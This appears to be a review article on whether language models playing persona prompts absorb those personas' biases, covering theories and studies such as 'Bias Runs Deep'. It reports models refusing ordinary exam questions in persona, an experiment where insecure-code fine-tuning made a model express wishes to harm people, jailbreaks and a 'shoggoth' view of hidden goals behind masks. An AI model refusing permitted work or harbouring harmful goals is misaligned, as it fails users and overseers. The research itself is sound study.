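# When a language model playing a person takes on that person's biases

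## What a persona prompt does and what counts as taking on a bias

A large language model is a program that continues text. People often steer one with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a given person or kind of person, such as "You are a lifelong Democrat." Researchers use these prompts to simulate survey respondents or predict votes, and companies use them to set a chatbot's manner. People have biases, and others hold false beliefs about them. The text a model learns from contains many examples of both. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether these biases affect only how the model portrays the persona or also how it does other tasks, including arithmetic.

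*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports an early example of this difficulty in ChatGPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. When asked directly who is better at mathematics, the model answered that physical disability makes no difference. When instructed to be a physically disabled person, it responded to a mathematics question that it could not answer because of the disability. When instructed to be able-bodied, it answered the same question correctly.

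*Bias Runs Deep* treats the refusal as the more revealing of the two answers, evidence of a deep bias beneath "superficial words". But the model may only have been predicting, badly, what a disabled person would write, while its own handling of mathematics stayed the same. Or perhaps neither answer is more the model's own than the other. Choosing between these readings requires some account of what a language model does when it plays a person.

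### How one model produces many speakers

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this prediction as a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far. To get an answer, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

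Many people with different knowledge and conflicting views wrote the training text, so a model has to track who is writing to predict it well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some model of Obama, and continuing a forum discussion requires some model of what each participant wants. The same network can therefore write as a physicist in one context and a flat-earther in another.

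A persona prompt changes the context and nothing else. Roughly, with $c$ standing for a possible speaker:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid \text{prompt}) \, P(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})$$

The prompt "You are a lifelong Democrat" acts mainly on the first factor. It makes some speakers likely and others very unlikely, and the answer shifts accordingly. It doesn't change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

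The formula describes the model's behaviour, and the underlying mechanism may be quite different. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a network stores its possible characters as separate items, but they maintain that it never settles on one. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the player regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, the persona "a physically disabled person" leaves open a huge range of people, good and bad at mathematics, and each answer is a fresh draw from that range. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of anything, and what matters is the rate over many answers.

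For the chatbots that most people use, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing the Assistant's answers when they are helpful and accurate. The model therefore already has a strong tendency to answer as the Assistant when it receives a persona prompt. Most of the experiments compare the model's behavior under a persona prompt with its behavior on the same task without one, which is called the no-persona baseline.

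### Whose bias it is

The oldest of the three main accounts is *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. Janus separates the simulator, a trained network that works something like a law of physics for text, from the simulacra, the characters that appear when the network runs. Janus argues that the network does not share its characters' goals, since it would just as readily produce a character with the opposite goals. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to the model's own. This matters for mathematics questions because a network that can do algebra can also portray someone who can't. Training rewarded realism, which for janus means "predicting humans faithfully even when they are likely to be wrong".

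On this account, a bias that real people have belongs to the character who displays it, and its appearance shows only that the simulator can play such people. False stereotypes are harder to fit into this account. If disability has no bearing on algebra, an accurate prediction of a disabled person would not decline an algebra question because of the disability. But the network learned to predict text, including what other people have written about disabled people, so its prediction can match the text while misrepresenting the people. The error is then in the network's picture of the group, which makes it a fact about the simulator.

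Shanahan and colleagues go further in questioning whether anything lies behind the roles. They write that with a dialogue agent "it is role-play all the way down", and that the underlying model has no authentic voice. This conflicts with the reading in *Bias Runs Deep*. The denial that disability matters came from one role, the helpful assistant, and the refusal came from another, so the refusal can't show that the denial was insincere. Shanahan and colleagues argue the same way about jailbreaks, the prompts with which users coax a chatbot into threats or abuse. A jailbreak shows that the model can play disagreeable characters, but it doesn't reveal an entity with an agenda of its own.

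They also concede that once role-play has effects in the world, through the user or through tools such as email, the difference between an agent that pretends to act for itself and one that really does "starts to look a little moot". For example, a model that marks essays while playing a biased character gives biased marks, whether the bias belongs to the model or only to the character.

Both of these accounts deal mainly with models fresh from the prediction stage, but nearly all the experiments use models with Assistant training on top. Marks and colleagues, who published through the AI company Anthropic, address models with that added training. In its formal statement, *the persona selection model* makes four claims. First, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas. Second, post-training treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant and favours the versions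 of the Assistant who would have given the reinforced answer. Third, the result is still a distribution, so the context of a conversation can shift which Assistant appears. Fourth, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves.

Marks and colleagues are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network but see no problem in ascribing them to the Assistant, much as a reader ascribes beliefs to a character in a novel. On this view, a bias is the model's own to the extent that context or training changes what kind of character the Assistant is, and not when the Assistant is only playing somebody who has that bias. A small difference in the training examples can determine whether the Assistant's character changes. Researchers fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) on code with security holes that no user had requested, and the model began to express a wish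 to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the user's prompt in the same examples explicitly asked for insecure code, this broad change did not occur. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

It is an open question whether the Assistant is still present under a persona prompt, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine, and all goals belong to whichever persona is running. The prompt "You are a lifelong Democrat" would then replace the Assistant, leaving none of its opinions underneath. On the "actor" view, another human-like persona plays the one on display, so the Assistant could be acting the Democrat and could stop. The "router" view adds a simple mechanism that picks among personas. On the "shoggoth"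 view, named after a tentacled alien creature, the network itself has goals and uses personas as masks. Marks and colleagues say that the evidence does not strongly favor any of these views.

The theory has a further weakness. In the comments under *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that most of the theory's evidence would have fitted just as well if the results had been the opposite. Careless programmers write far more insecure code than malicious ones do, so a model that stayed harmless after the insecure-code training could also have counted as support. A co-author replied that the training examples look egregious, not careless, and pointed to a second experiment, in which training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The critic granted that the bird result was harder to explain both ways but still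 wanted predictions made in advance. Another commenter doubted that the distinction between the Assistant and the network will hold as reinforcement learning makes models less and less like text predictors. The first objection matters for persona prompts because, if the theory fits a bias that spreads as well as one that doesn't, it can't be used to predict which will happen, and experiments are needed to find out.

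### Asking as the person, about the person, and through an interview

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the persona prompts used in 47 earlier papers and found three formats. The direct format tells the model to be someone ("You are a Hispanic woman"). The third-person format describes someone ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). The interview format is a transcript in which an interviewee has already given her gender and race in reply to questions, and the model continues as the interviewee.

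The accounts above suggest why the choice of format might matter. The interview format is the closest of the three to simply continuing a document. In the direct format, the Assistant is told to be somebody else, so its own ideas about such people may influence the output. With a third-person request, the Assistant can remain the speaker. This is clearest in a forecasting prompt, such as "How would a lifelong Democrat answer this question?", where the Assistant only has to predict the answer, without playing the person. The third-person format used by Lutz and colleagues is not quite a forecasting prompt, because their tasks also require text from the persona's own perspective. They found that format alone changes how stereotyped the output is, and that the interview format produces the least stereotyped output of the three.

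### Biases that people have and biases that others pin on them

Suppose surveys show that committed Democrats rate a policy more highly when they hear that their own party proposed it. If a model playing "a lifelong Democrat" shows about the same shift, it has succeeded as a simulation. It has reproduced a portrayed bias, which is a bias that human data show the people being played really have. A stereotype bias is a false or exaggerated belief about a group that the model acts out when it plays a member of that group, which makes it a failure of simulation.

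Lutz and colleagues build a similar distinction into their scoring. They expect groups to differ on survey questions, and they measure how far the model's answers are from those real members of the group gave to the Pew Research Center. They treat differences between groups in self-descriptions as a warning sign, because there is little evidence that race and gender alone distinguish how people describe themselves. For example, although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. Lutz and colleagues read this as reflecting the stereotype of the perpetual foreigner.

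They are probably right, but they infer this from the prompts being in English, without counting how often Hispanic Americans mix languages when they write about themselves. Some do, and a modest rate of switching in social media biographies might be accurate. Without human data on the same task, nobody can say for certain which kind of bias a persona has displayed. The disabled persona who declines mathematics is an easier case, since the supposed limitation doesn't follow from the disability.

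### Five tests of adoption

A model asked for its view of a tax bill will probably answer differently if the prompt begins with "You are a lifelong Democrat", and it should. The new answer doesn't show whether the model is only predicting what a Democrat would say or has started to reason as one, because both produce the same words. Prediction here means producing what a person would say while the model's own answers, reasoning and internal representations stay as they were. Adoption means that the portrayed view shapes what the model itself does, and it comes in degrees. "What the model itself does" can simply mean what the same model does without a persona. This requires no metaphysical claim, and it works even if that baseline is one more role, as Shanahan and colleagues would describe it.

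Asking the model who it is doesn't help either. In *Personascope* (2026), a work in progress, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used four methods to give OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the persona of the villain Voldemort, and all four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples in the prompt refused, while the version built from a two-sentence instruction recommended turning the public against them.

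Separating prediction from adoption takes evidence of other kinds, and five questions cover most of what researchers have tried.

1. Does the bias reach tasks that did not ask for the person's opinion? A Democrat's view of a tax bill is what the prompt requested, and a Democrat's long division is not. An effect on the second is leakage. A good test compares the persona with a contrasting one as well as with no persona, since playing any role at all might cost some accuracy. Leakage still has an innocent reading, because the model may have taken the question to be "what would this person write in the exam?"

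2. Does the model reason from it? Sometimes the written working states the bias as a premise, as when the disabled persona cites the disability. Sometimes the answers get worse and the working never mentions why, which is an implicit reasoning bias. Written reasoning is awkward evidence, though. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model treats its reasoning as part of the character's behaviour or as computation that serves to produce the character. If it is part of the character, a biased chain of reasoning may be just more script.

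3. Does the model defend it when challenged? A defence in character proves little, since a faithful actor would put one up too. More telling is what happens after a request to drop the part. Berczi and colleagues ask the model to "step out of any character you may have been playing" and to say who it is. The same move works for a bias: ask for the model's own judgment of the claim that the character has just defended.

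4. Does the model represent it as true? This one needs access to the inside of the network, usually through a truth probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones.

5. Does it outlast the role? A prompt leaves the weights alone, so a new conversation without the prompt starts clean, and the thing to check is whether the bias lingers in the same conversation after the role has ended. Fine-tuning does change the weights. A bias that gets in that way can turn up in conversations where nobody asked for a role.

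## Exam questions answered in persona: the 2023 study of 19 identities

The refusal by the "physically disabled" ChatGPT is one of about 1.5 million answers that Shashank Gupta and six colleagues collected for *Bias Runs Deep*. They posted the study in 2023 and published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know whether a persona irrelevant to the task changes how well a model reasons. All four models they tested are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but later experiments of this kind are hard to interpret for the same reasons.

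### The design

Gupta and colleagues used about 4,200 questions in 24 sets. Twenty-two sets are subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams that runs from abstract algebra to professional law. The other two cover writing short Python programs and reasoning about athletes and what they do. Each program must pass a set of tests, and every other question has a fixed right answer. None of the questions are about the persona's opinions, so a lower score under a persona counts as leakage.

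The researchers put the persona in the system prompt, the part of the input that sets up a whole conversation. The exam question followed in the user's message, with a request to show the work. They worded the persona prompt in three ways:

- "You are" the persona, followed by "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona."
- Adopt the identity, and answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity".
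- Take the role, with the warning that it is critical to stay "true to the characteristics and attributes of this role".

The researchers chose the three wordings of the persona instruction from ten candidates. To test each one, they told the model to be an "18-year-old physically-disabled Jewish blonde African-American queer" and asked about its age, hair colour, religion and so on. They rejected any wording under which the model got one of these wrong, then picked three of the rest that were phrased differently.

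Each persona answered each question nine times, in three runs for each of the three wordings. The researchers repeated the runs because the answers varied even at the setting where the model always picks its most likely next token. They ran this full set of tests only on the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. They tested the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat on 12 of the personas each, with one wording and one run.

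The researchers used three baselines. One had no persona, and the other two used the same persona prompts with "Human" or "Average Human" in place of the identity. Scores with "Human" and with no persona did not differ significantly, so the researchers treated the two as equivalent and measured most of the personas' losses against "Human".

They report these losses as relative drops. If $A$ is the share of questions answered correctly, then

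$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{A_{\text{Human}} - A_{\text{persona}}}{A_{\text{Human}}}$$

In an invented example, "Human" gets 60 of 100 questions right and a persona gets 45, a loss of 15 percentage points and a relative drop of 25%. A fall from 20 right answers to 15 is also a 25% drop, so on a hard subject a difference of a few questions can produce a large relative drop. Several of the subjects with the most striking results, including college chemistry and college mathematics, have only 99 questions.

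### Which personas lost marks, and in which subjects

When the June version of ChatGPT-3.5 played a physically disabled person or a religious person, its overall accuracy fell by more than 35%. When it played a man, a woman or a Caucasian person, its accuracy didn't fall significantly. Gupta and colleagues also counted the subjects in which each persona had a statistically significant drop.

| Group | Subjects with a significant drop, out of 24 |
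|---|---|
| Disability | physically disabled 23, able-bodied 2 |
| Religion | religious 21, atheist 20, Christian 17, Jewish 8 |
| Politics | Trump supporter 12, lifelong Republican 8, lifelong Democrat 5, Obama supporter 2 |
| Race | African 4, Hispanic 2, Asian 1, Caucasian 0 |
| Gender | non-binary 3, transgender woman 1, transgender man 1, man 0, woman 0 |

The paper's headline figure of 80% comes from the 16 of 19 personas that have a drop on at least one subject. That is a low bar, because at a 5% significance level, 24 comparisons produce about one spurious difference on average even if the persona has no effect. The single-subject drops for the Asian and transgender personas therefore mean very little. Chance can't explain the drops on 23 of 24 subjects for the disabled persona, 20 for the atheist persona, or 21 for the religious one.

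The losses varied a lot between subjects. The religious persona's score fell 69% on college chemistry but only 11% on high school world history, which was not statistically significant. World history was one of the worst subjects for the disabled persona, whose score fell 64%. Guessing on an exam with four options gets a quarter of the answers right. A 69% drop from any score below 80% ends up lower than that, and this model averaged less than 70% over the whole set. Unanswered questions would push a score below the level of guessing, which poor reasoning about chemistry would not normally do.

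Scores also differed between personas within the same group. The disabled persona scored 48% lower than the able-bodied one in mathematics and 23% lower in ethics. The religious persona scored 45% lower than the atheist in computer science and 33% lower in the natural sciences, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or ethics. The Trump supporter scored 27% lower than the Obama supporter on questions about moral scenarios and 49% lower on the Python programs.

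The other three models had biases too, but against different groups. The last five columns of the next table show, for each group, the largest number of subjects, out of 24, on which any two of its personas differed.

| Model | Personas affected | Disability | Religion | Politics | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, June 2023 | 16 of 19 | 23 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, November 2023 | 12 of 12 | 23 | 23 | 4 | 23 | 23 |
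| Llama-2-70b-chat | 10 of 12 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 5 of 12 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The second column corresponds to the paper's percentages: 80% for the June ChatGPT-3.5, 100% for the November version, 80% for Llama-2 and 42% for GPT-4-Turbo. These aren't strictly comparable, because the June figure includes any persona whose score dropped on at least one subject, while the others are based on accuracy over all the questions in a single run. The five affected personas in GPT-4-Turbo (disabled, religious, atheist, Trump supporter and Obama supporter) differed only slightly from "Human" overall, but gaps between two personas on a single subject were as large as 20%.

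Shared training text doesn't seem to fully explain these biases, which *Bias Runs Deep* calls deep-rooted. In the table, Llama-2 barely distinguished disabled from able-bodied people, and the November ChatGPT-3.5 had large racial and gender gaps that the June version lacked. Some of these differences could be noise, since the results come from one wording and one run. But a bias that appears between two releases of the same product probably comes largely from the later stages of training, which developers change between versions. Such a bias may also be absent from other models. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports only negligible and mostly random differences between personas on MMLU.

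### Refusals and silent errors

Some of the lost marks are easy to spot because the model abstained. Gupta and colleagues read through the answers and found that it often declined a question and gave the persona as its reason. Playing a Trump supporter, it declined a chemistry question, saying it supported the President's policies "rather than focusing on scientific knowledge or academic subjects". Playing a physically disabled person, it said it could not read anything related to the sociologist Durkheim. Playing an African person, it said it knew nothing about virtual memory and gave its expertise as "culture, history, and traditions".

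Abstentions made up 58% of all errors for the disabled persona, 49% for the religious one and 35% for the atheist. For the personas defined by politics, race or gender, they made up less than 11%. The researchers could not tell whether the abstentions came from the original training on text, from later training on human feedback or from a filter that OpenAI had added. The wording suggests that the model may have kept the Assistant's habit of declining and given the persona's identity as the reason. In 2023, ChatGPT often turned down requests with a sentence that began "As an AI language model", and "As a physically-disabled person, I am unable to" has the same form.

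Other errors come without such a statement. To isolate them, the researchers compared two personas' scores on only the questions that the model had answered under both. In the invented example, suppose that the persona with 45 right answers refused 20 of the 100 questions. On the remaining 80, "Human" might have 48 right and the persona 45. The drop is then about 6% instead of 25%, so refusals account for most of the original gap, and the gap that remains is implicit reasoning bias.

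Some gaps remained when the comparison was limited to questions that both personas had answered. The researchers single out college mathematics, where the Trump supporter scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter. This is a weak example because the set of answered questions changes from run to run, so the analysis used one wording and one run, on a subject with at most 99 questions. If the Obama supporter had got 36 right, a 39% drop would be 14 questions. There were also five pairs of personas and 24 subjects to choose from, and the most extreme result among so many comparisons is usually partly due to chance. In the averages over nine runs, college mathematics is not among the five subjects with the widest gaps between these two personas, and the fifth-widest gap is 16.9%.

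For the disabled persona, abstentions may account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy, with silent errors adding little. If "Human" gets, say, 60% of the questions right, a 35% relative drop leaves the disabled persona with 39% right and 61% wrong. If 58% of those errors are abstentions, the model refused about 35% of all the questions and answered about 65%. It got 39 of those 65 right, or 60%, the same as "Human". The model might have refused the harder questions, though, and then a 60% score on the easier ones could still include some silent errors caused by the persona. The preprint of *Bias Runs Deep* also notes that the gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas narrows when abstentions are excluded.

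The Trump supporter persona is better evidence of implicit reasoning bias. Its scores dropped on 12 subjects, and abstentions make up only a small part of its errors, so most of its losses must come from questions that the model tried to answer. Some of its errors may still not be reasoning errors. The researchers used a program to extract the final answer from a set closing sentence, so a reply that stayed in character and omitted that sentence would presumably count as wrong.

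### Whether the model was only obeying

All three wordings require the model to stay within the persona, and one explicitly requires it to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. A model that then scores lower may simply be following the prompt. People can have good reasons to ask for this, and a simulated weak student's wrong answers, for example, would not usually be called a bias. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) gives this example, in which real students learn by finding and explaining the simulated student's mistakes.

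Gupta and colleagues don't address this objection directly. Their closest response is a remark in their methods that there is "no justifiable reason" for any of the 19 personas to score lower on any of the subjects. A physically disabled person can know as much world history as anyone else, so imitating one accurately shouldn't lower a model's score. The baseline persona "Human" came with the same demands as the others, yet the model scored as well with it as with no persona. The demand to stay in a role therefore doesn't lower scores by itself.

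The "Human" persona, though, specifies almost nothing for the model to act out. "Average Human" is a stricter comparison because it implies limited knowledge, and some of the personas scored lower than even "Average Human" did.

I would put more weight on the personas that lost nothing.

An ordinary man or woman would do badly on a college chemistry exam. If the model had been imitating ordinary people's knowledge, its scores for those two personas should have dropped too, but they didn't. Because the prompt makes the persona's abilities part of the task, obedience can explain why scores fall at all, but not why they fall for only some identities. That depends on what the model associates with each group.

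For the disabled persona, this association is a stereotype bias. The religious persona's scores fell heavily in chemistry but hardly at all in history, which matches a familiar belief that religion and science are incompatible. The political gaps are a little less clear, because real supporters of Obama and Trump may differ somewhat in schooling and the study has no human scores to compare with. But most supporters of either man can't write Python at all, so a 49% gap between the two personas on programming doesn't plausibly reflect real supporters.

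Stereotypes explain the atheist persona's results less well. There is no common belief that atheists are bad at most school subjects, but this persona's scores dropped on 20 of the 24. The model refused one question about the poverty line, saying that as an atheist it did not believe in a line "drawn by any higher power or divine authority". This looks more like a role taken absurdly far than a prejudice about what atheists know.

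A side experiment with combined identities supports the same conclusion. The model scored higher as a physically disabled religious person than as either a physically disabled person or a religious person. If it consistently believed that both groups lack ability, combining the identities should have lowered its score at least as much as either one alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that on questions where only one of the identities triggers the bias, the other softens it. Another possibility is that a persona with only one attribute gives the model little else to act out.

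The experiment doesn't show whether the drop depends on telling the model to stay in role. The ten candidate prompts included a bare "You are" plus the persona, but the researchers did not use it in the main study. This omission matters because wording affects the results. In the preprint of *Bias Runs Deep*, the most harmful of the three wordings raised the disabled persona's average drop from 40% to 53% and widened the gap between the Obama and Trump supporters on the Python programs from 49% to 72%. If the bare prompt produced no drop, the drop in the main study would look like a bad prediction made on request. A drop under the bare prompt would be better evidence that the model takes on the persona's biases, because nobody would have asked it to limit what it knows.

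### Prompts meant to remove the bias

Gupta and colleagues also tried to correct the bias in the June version of ChatGPT-3.5 with extra instructions. They tested 12 additions to the wording that calls it critical to stay true to the role. Eleven were general, and one gave the persona a profession suited to the subject. The table shows a selection, with each gap averaged over four subjects. These were history, law, mathematics and physics for the disability pair, and physics, chemistry, machine learning and computer science for the religion pair.

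| Addition to the persona prompt | Disabled below able-bodied | Religious below atheist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 53% |
| Don't refuse to answer | 48% | 51% |
| Refusing is not acceptable | 26% | 46% |
| Make every effort, within the scope of the role | 39% | 83% |
| Make no stereotypical assumptions | 35% | 40% |
| The role has abilities equal to any human's | 25% | 54% |
| The persona is an expert in the subject | 50% | 20% |
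| A named profession, such as "historian" | 6% | 1% |

The researchers conclude that the general instructions have "minimal to no effect", but their full results are somewhat better than that. Four of the 11 general instructions narrowed the disability gap in all four subjects. The reminder that the role's abilities equal those of any human cut that gap from 71% to 36% in history and from 38% to 18% in mathematics, but it had no effect on the gap for the religious persona. The main text illustrates the failure with the "expert in the subject" instruction, which has the smallest gap of the 11 when both pairs are averaged. But it gives figures only for the disability pair, where that instruction made the mathematics result much worse. None of the general instructions came close to closing the gap for both pairs.

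The instruction to make every effort "while staying within the scope of this role" did the most harm, widening the religious persona's gap from 53% to 83%. This supports the obedience objection, because the instruction repeats the demand to keep to the persona's limits. The researchers kept that demand in every prompt, so every other addition had to counteract it.

Such instructions have fared no better in later work on other tasks. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), a study of the user profiles that models invent, a debiasing prompt produced no statistically significant improvement on any dimension of bias. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reviews further studies and concludes that changing the prompt does not affect a model's underlying bias.

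The model scored far better when the persona included a profession. As "a physically-disabled historian", it came within 2.5% of its score as an able-bodied historian, and the scores for the two lawyers were within 0.5% of each other. Adding one noun to the prompt was enough to bring out the model's knowledge, so the original persona had evidently restricted what the model wrote without damaging its ability. For the refusals, this is closer to a bad prediction of how the person would answer than to adoption of the person's biases.

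Gupta and colleagues consider adding a profession to the persona a limited remedy. The user has to know in advance which expertise a task calls for, and the expertise needed can change mid-conversation. Some tasks have no obvious matching profession, such as their example of writing a poem that explains magnetism to a seven-year-old. Adding a profession also leaves the stereotype in place, since the model still portrays a disabled person with no stated profession as knowing little history.

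## Whether the accuracy effect holds for other models, prompts and agents

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used bare persona prompts, which the main experiment of *Bias Runs Deep* left out. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and five smaller open models prompts that began "You are a" and named one of 162 personas, including "gay person", "dentist" and Fidel Castro. All seven models are now obsolete, but obedience is a weaker explanation for these results than for the 2023 results.

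Luz de Araujo and Roth also ran "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it to measure how much scores vary with wording alone. They used three tests with right answers: MMLU, the exam collection from the 2023 study; TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions; and BBQ, short scenes about members of social groups. Half of the BBQ scenes leave out the information needed to answer, so their right answer is "unknown".

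The widest gap between two personas was 38.56 percentage points, on TruthfulQA with GPT-3.5, where "asexual person" scored highest and "person with fascism ideology" lowest. Averaged over the three tests, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points in GPT-3.5 and 4.58 in GPT-4, the smallest of any model. These figures compare the extremes of 162 scores, so they overstate the typical effect, and they don't measure the loss from the no-persona baseline. But in every model, scores varied more across personas than across paraphrases of "helpful assistant", which mostly stayed close to that baseline, so wording alone doesn't account for the spread.

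TruthfulQA is a doubtful test of leakage. A fascist who believes popular falsehoods is a plausible character, and the model may only have been predicting his answers. MMLU is a better test. On average across the seven models, personas with more education scored higher, which is reasonable simulation. Men and women also scored higher than nonbinary and transgender people, but gender identity is no reason to expect different scores. The prompt with no persona ranked first on MMLU as a whole, so some of the loss seems to come from playing any role. Even on the law subjects, the legal personas had an average rank of fourth, while the prompt with no persona ranked second.

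Luz de Araujo and Roth also used BBQ to measure bias, counting how often answers, right or wrong, matched a stereotype. All 18 personas whose own group appears in the test ranked better on bias against that group than on bias overall. The Christian persona, for example, was among the most biased overall and among the least biased against Christians. But accuracy on questions about the persona's own group got worse. When the right answer was "unknown", the model tended to name a member of the persona's group anyway. It made this new error more often when the answer went against the stereotype, which partly explains the lower bias scores.

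Personas also changed the attitudes the models expressed, though within limits. On a questionnaire about racist beliefs, most personas scored around 3 or less out of 5, but in GPT-3.5 Benito Mussolini scored 4.61 and Adolf Hitler 4.08. The researchers then had the personas rate 626 tweets for offensiveness and racism and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. In all models but the weakest, attitudes were related to ratings roughly as they are in people. However, people with more racist beliefs find tweets that target black people less offensive and tweets written in African-American English more offensive, whereas most of the models' personas did not separate the two kinds of tweet, which makes them a crude simulation of the bias they portray.

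The refusals differed from the abstentions of 2023 because the model often declined the role itself, with replies such as "I cannot be a gay person, as I am an artificial intelligence". Refusal rates were erratic. Google's Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On the attitude questions, GPT-4 refused 97.85% of the time as the Austrian politician Jörg Haider and 22.82% as Rosa Luxemburg, although its stated reason, that it could not answer as a real person, applies equally to both. This pattern looks more like safety training triggered by particular words than a belief about what black people or politicians can do.

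### Why an exam can miss a bias

A year later, the workshop paper *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* found almost no effect of persona on accuracy in the same kind of exam. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B on 1,800 MMLU questions from 18 subjects, comparing personas that differed by sex, ethnicity or type of migrant. Of 720 comparisons, five were statistically significant, though chance alone could produce up to about 36. Two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Qwen, for example, scored 96% on high school psychology with every persona and with none.

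This failed replication is weaker evidence against the accuracy effect than it seems. The personas did not include the disabled, religious or political identities that lost the most accuracy in 2023. They did cover sex and ethnicity, which had large effects in the November version of ChatGPT-3.5, so the null result still counts against a general effect. Unlike the earlier prompts, this one demanded a single letter and no other text, so the model could not write out reasoning in character or claim that its persona, such as a refugee, was unable to do physics.

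The same four models showed clearer bias on two other tasks. In one, a user introduced as male or female answered an exam question, and the model judged whether the answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. In the other, the user asked what salary to request for a job in Denver. The researchers collected 30 replies for each combination of persona, field and seniority, and 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant. In many of these, the suggested salary was lower for women than for men, and it was mostly lower for refugees than for expatriates. When the researchers combined traits, the models advised a "male Asian expatriate" to request a significantly higher salary than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 settings.

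In both tasks the persona belonged to the user, and the model answered as the Assistant. It treated users differently depending on their persona, which is discrimination but not leakage from a role. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model playing a refugee would ask for less money.

The choice of task probably still explains much of the contrast. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 95% without a persona and 80% with one. At the settings used for the exam, it will pick that letter almost every time either way, and the score won't change. A salary can move by any amount, so a similar effect shows up in the average of 30 replies. A persona changes an exam score only when its effect is large enough to change the chosen answer, or when the model has room to write out reasoning that leads to a different one.

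### Tests on newer models

More recent studies tend to find that personas have small effects on accuracy, and often the same effect for every persona. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (October 2026), the frontier models' scores differed by at most 0.8 points across ten personas. Under every persona, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.1 to 12.8 points and another model lost five to six. When all the personas shift a score by about the same amount, the particular identity is unlikely to be the cause, and the extra sentence in the prompt is a more likely one.

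Results in programming are similar. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) told two models about the developer they were assisting, using 18 combinations of nationality, gender and experience. On competition problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.54 points on average, while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B improved by 3.4% to 5.7% under every description. The persona again described the user, so this is only loosely comparable with the Python test of 2023. Signs of the developer's background appeared in up to 70% of the reasoning traces. But a model can mention an identity throughout its reasoning and still write nearly the same program, which is a reason not to treat such mentions as proof that it reasoned from the identity.

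Role-playing has other drawbacks that these tests don't measure. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests in which users had assigned a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and ran each request with and without the role. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and four Qwen3.5 models. A program checked whether the answers obeyed explicit constraints, such as writing exactly eight sentences. With the role, compliance fell in all eight models, by 20 points in GPT-5.4, 17 in Claude and 30 in Llama. Longer answers did not explain the drop. Ratings of expert depth rose in seven of the eight models.

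When a model playing a cardiologist ignores a sentence limit, the result serves as a control, because people don't associate that behaviour with cardiologists. It shows that a role can interfere with a task in recent models even when no social stereotype is attached to it. Expert roles can also lower multiple-choice scores. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) uses a version of MMLU that compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, so refusals and broken formats can't lower the score. Ji and colleagues summarise it as finding that performance fell on tasks that require retrieving knowledge and improved on tasks that depend on alignment training.

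### Agents that act in a role

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or making moves in a game. A persona's slight effect could matter more for an agent, because each action changes the situation for the next. If a persona altered one move in 50, about a third of 20-move games would take a different course.

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, tested 23 personas (three genders, six races or origins, six religions and eight occupations) on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The five benchmarks covered household chores in a simulated home, online shopping to a customer's specification, a competitive card game, operating-system commands and database queries.

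The headline loss of 26.2% comes from a single combination of model, task and persona. DeepSeek-V3's score in the card game fell from 71.2 without a persona to 45.0 when it played a person from Africa. The drop is 26.2 percentage points, or 37% of the original score, which is how the 2023 exam study measured losses. Scores on commands and database queries typically changed by only 2% to 5%.

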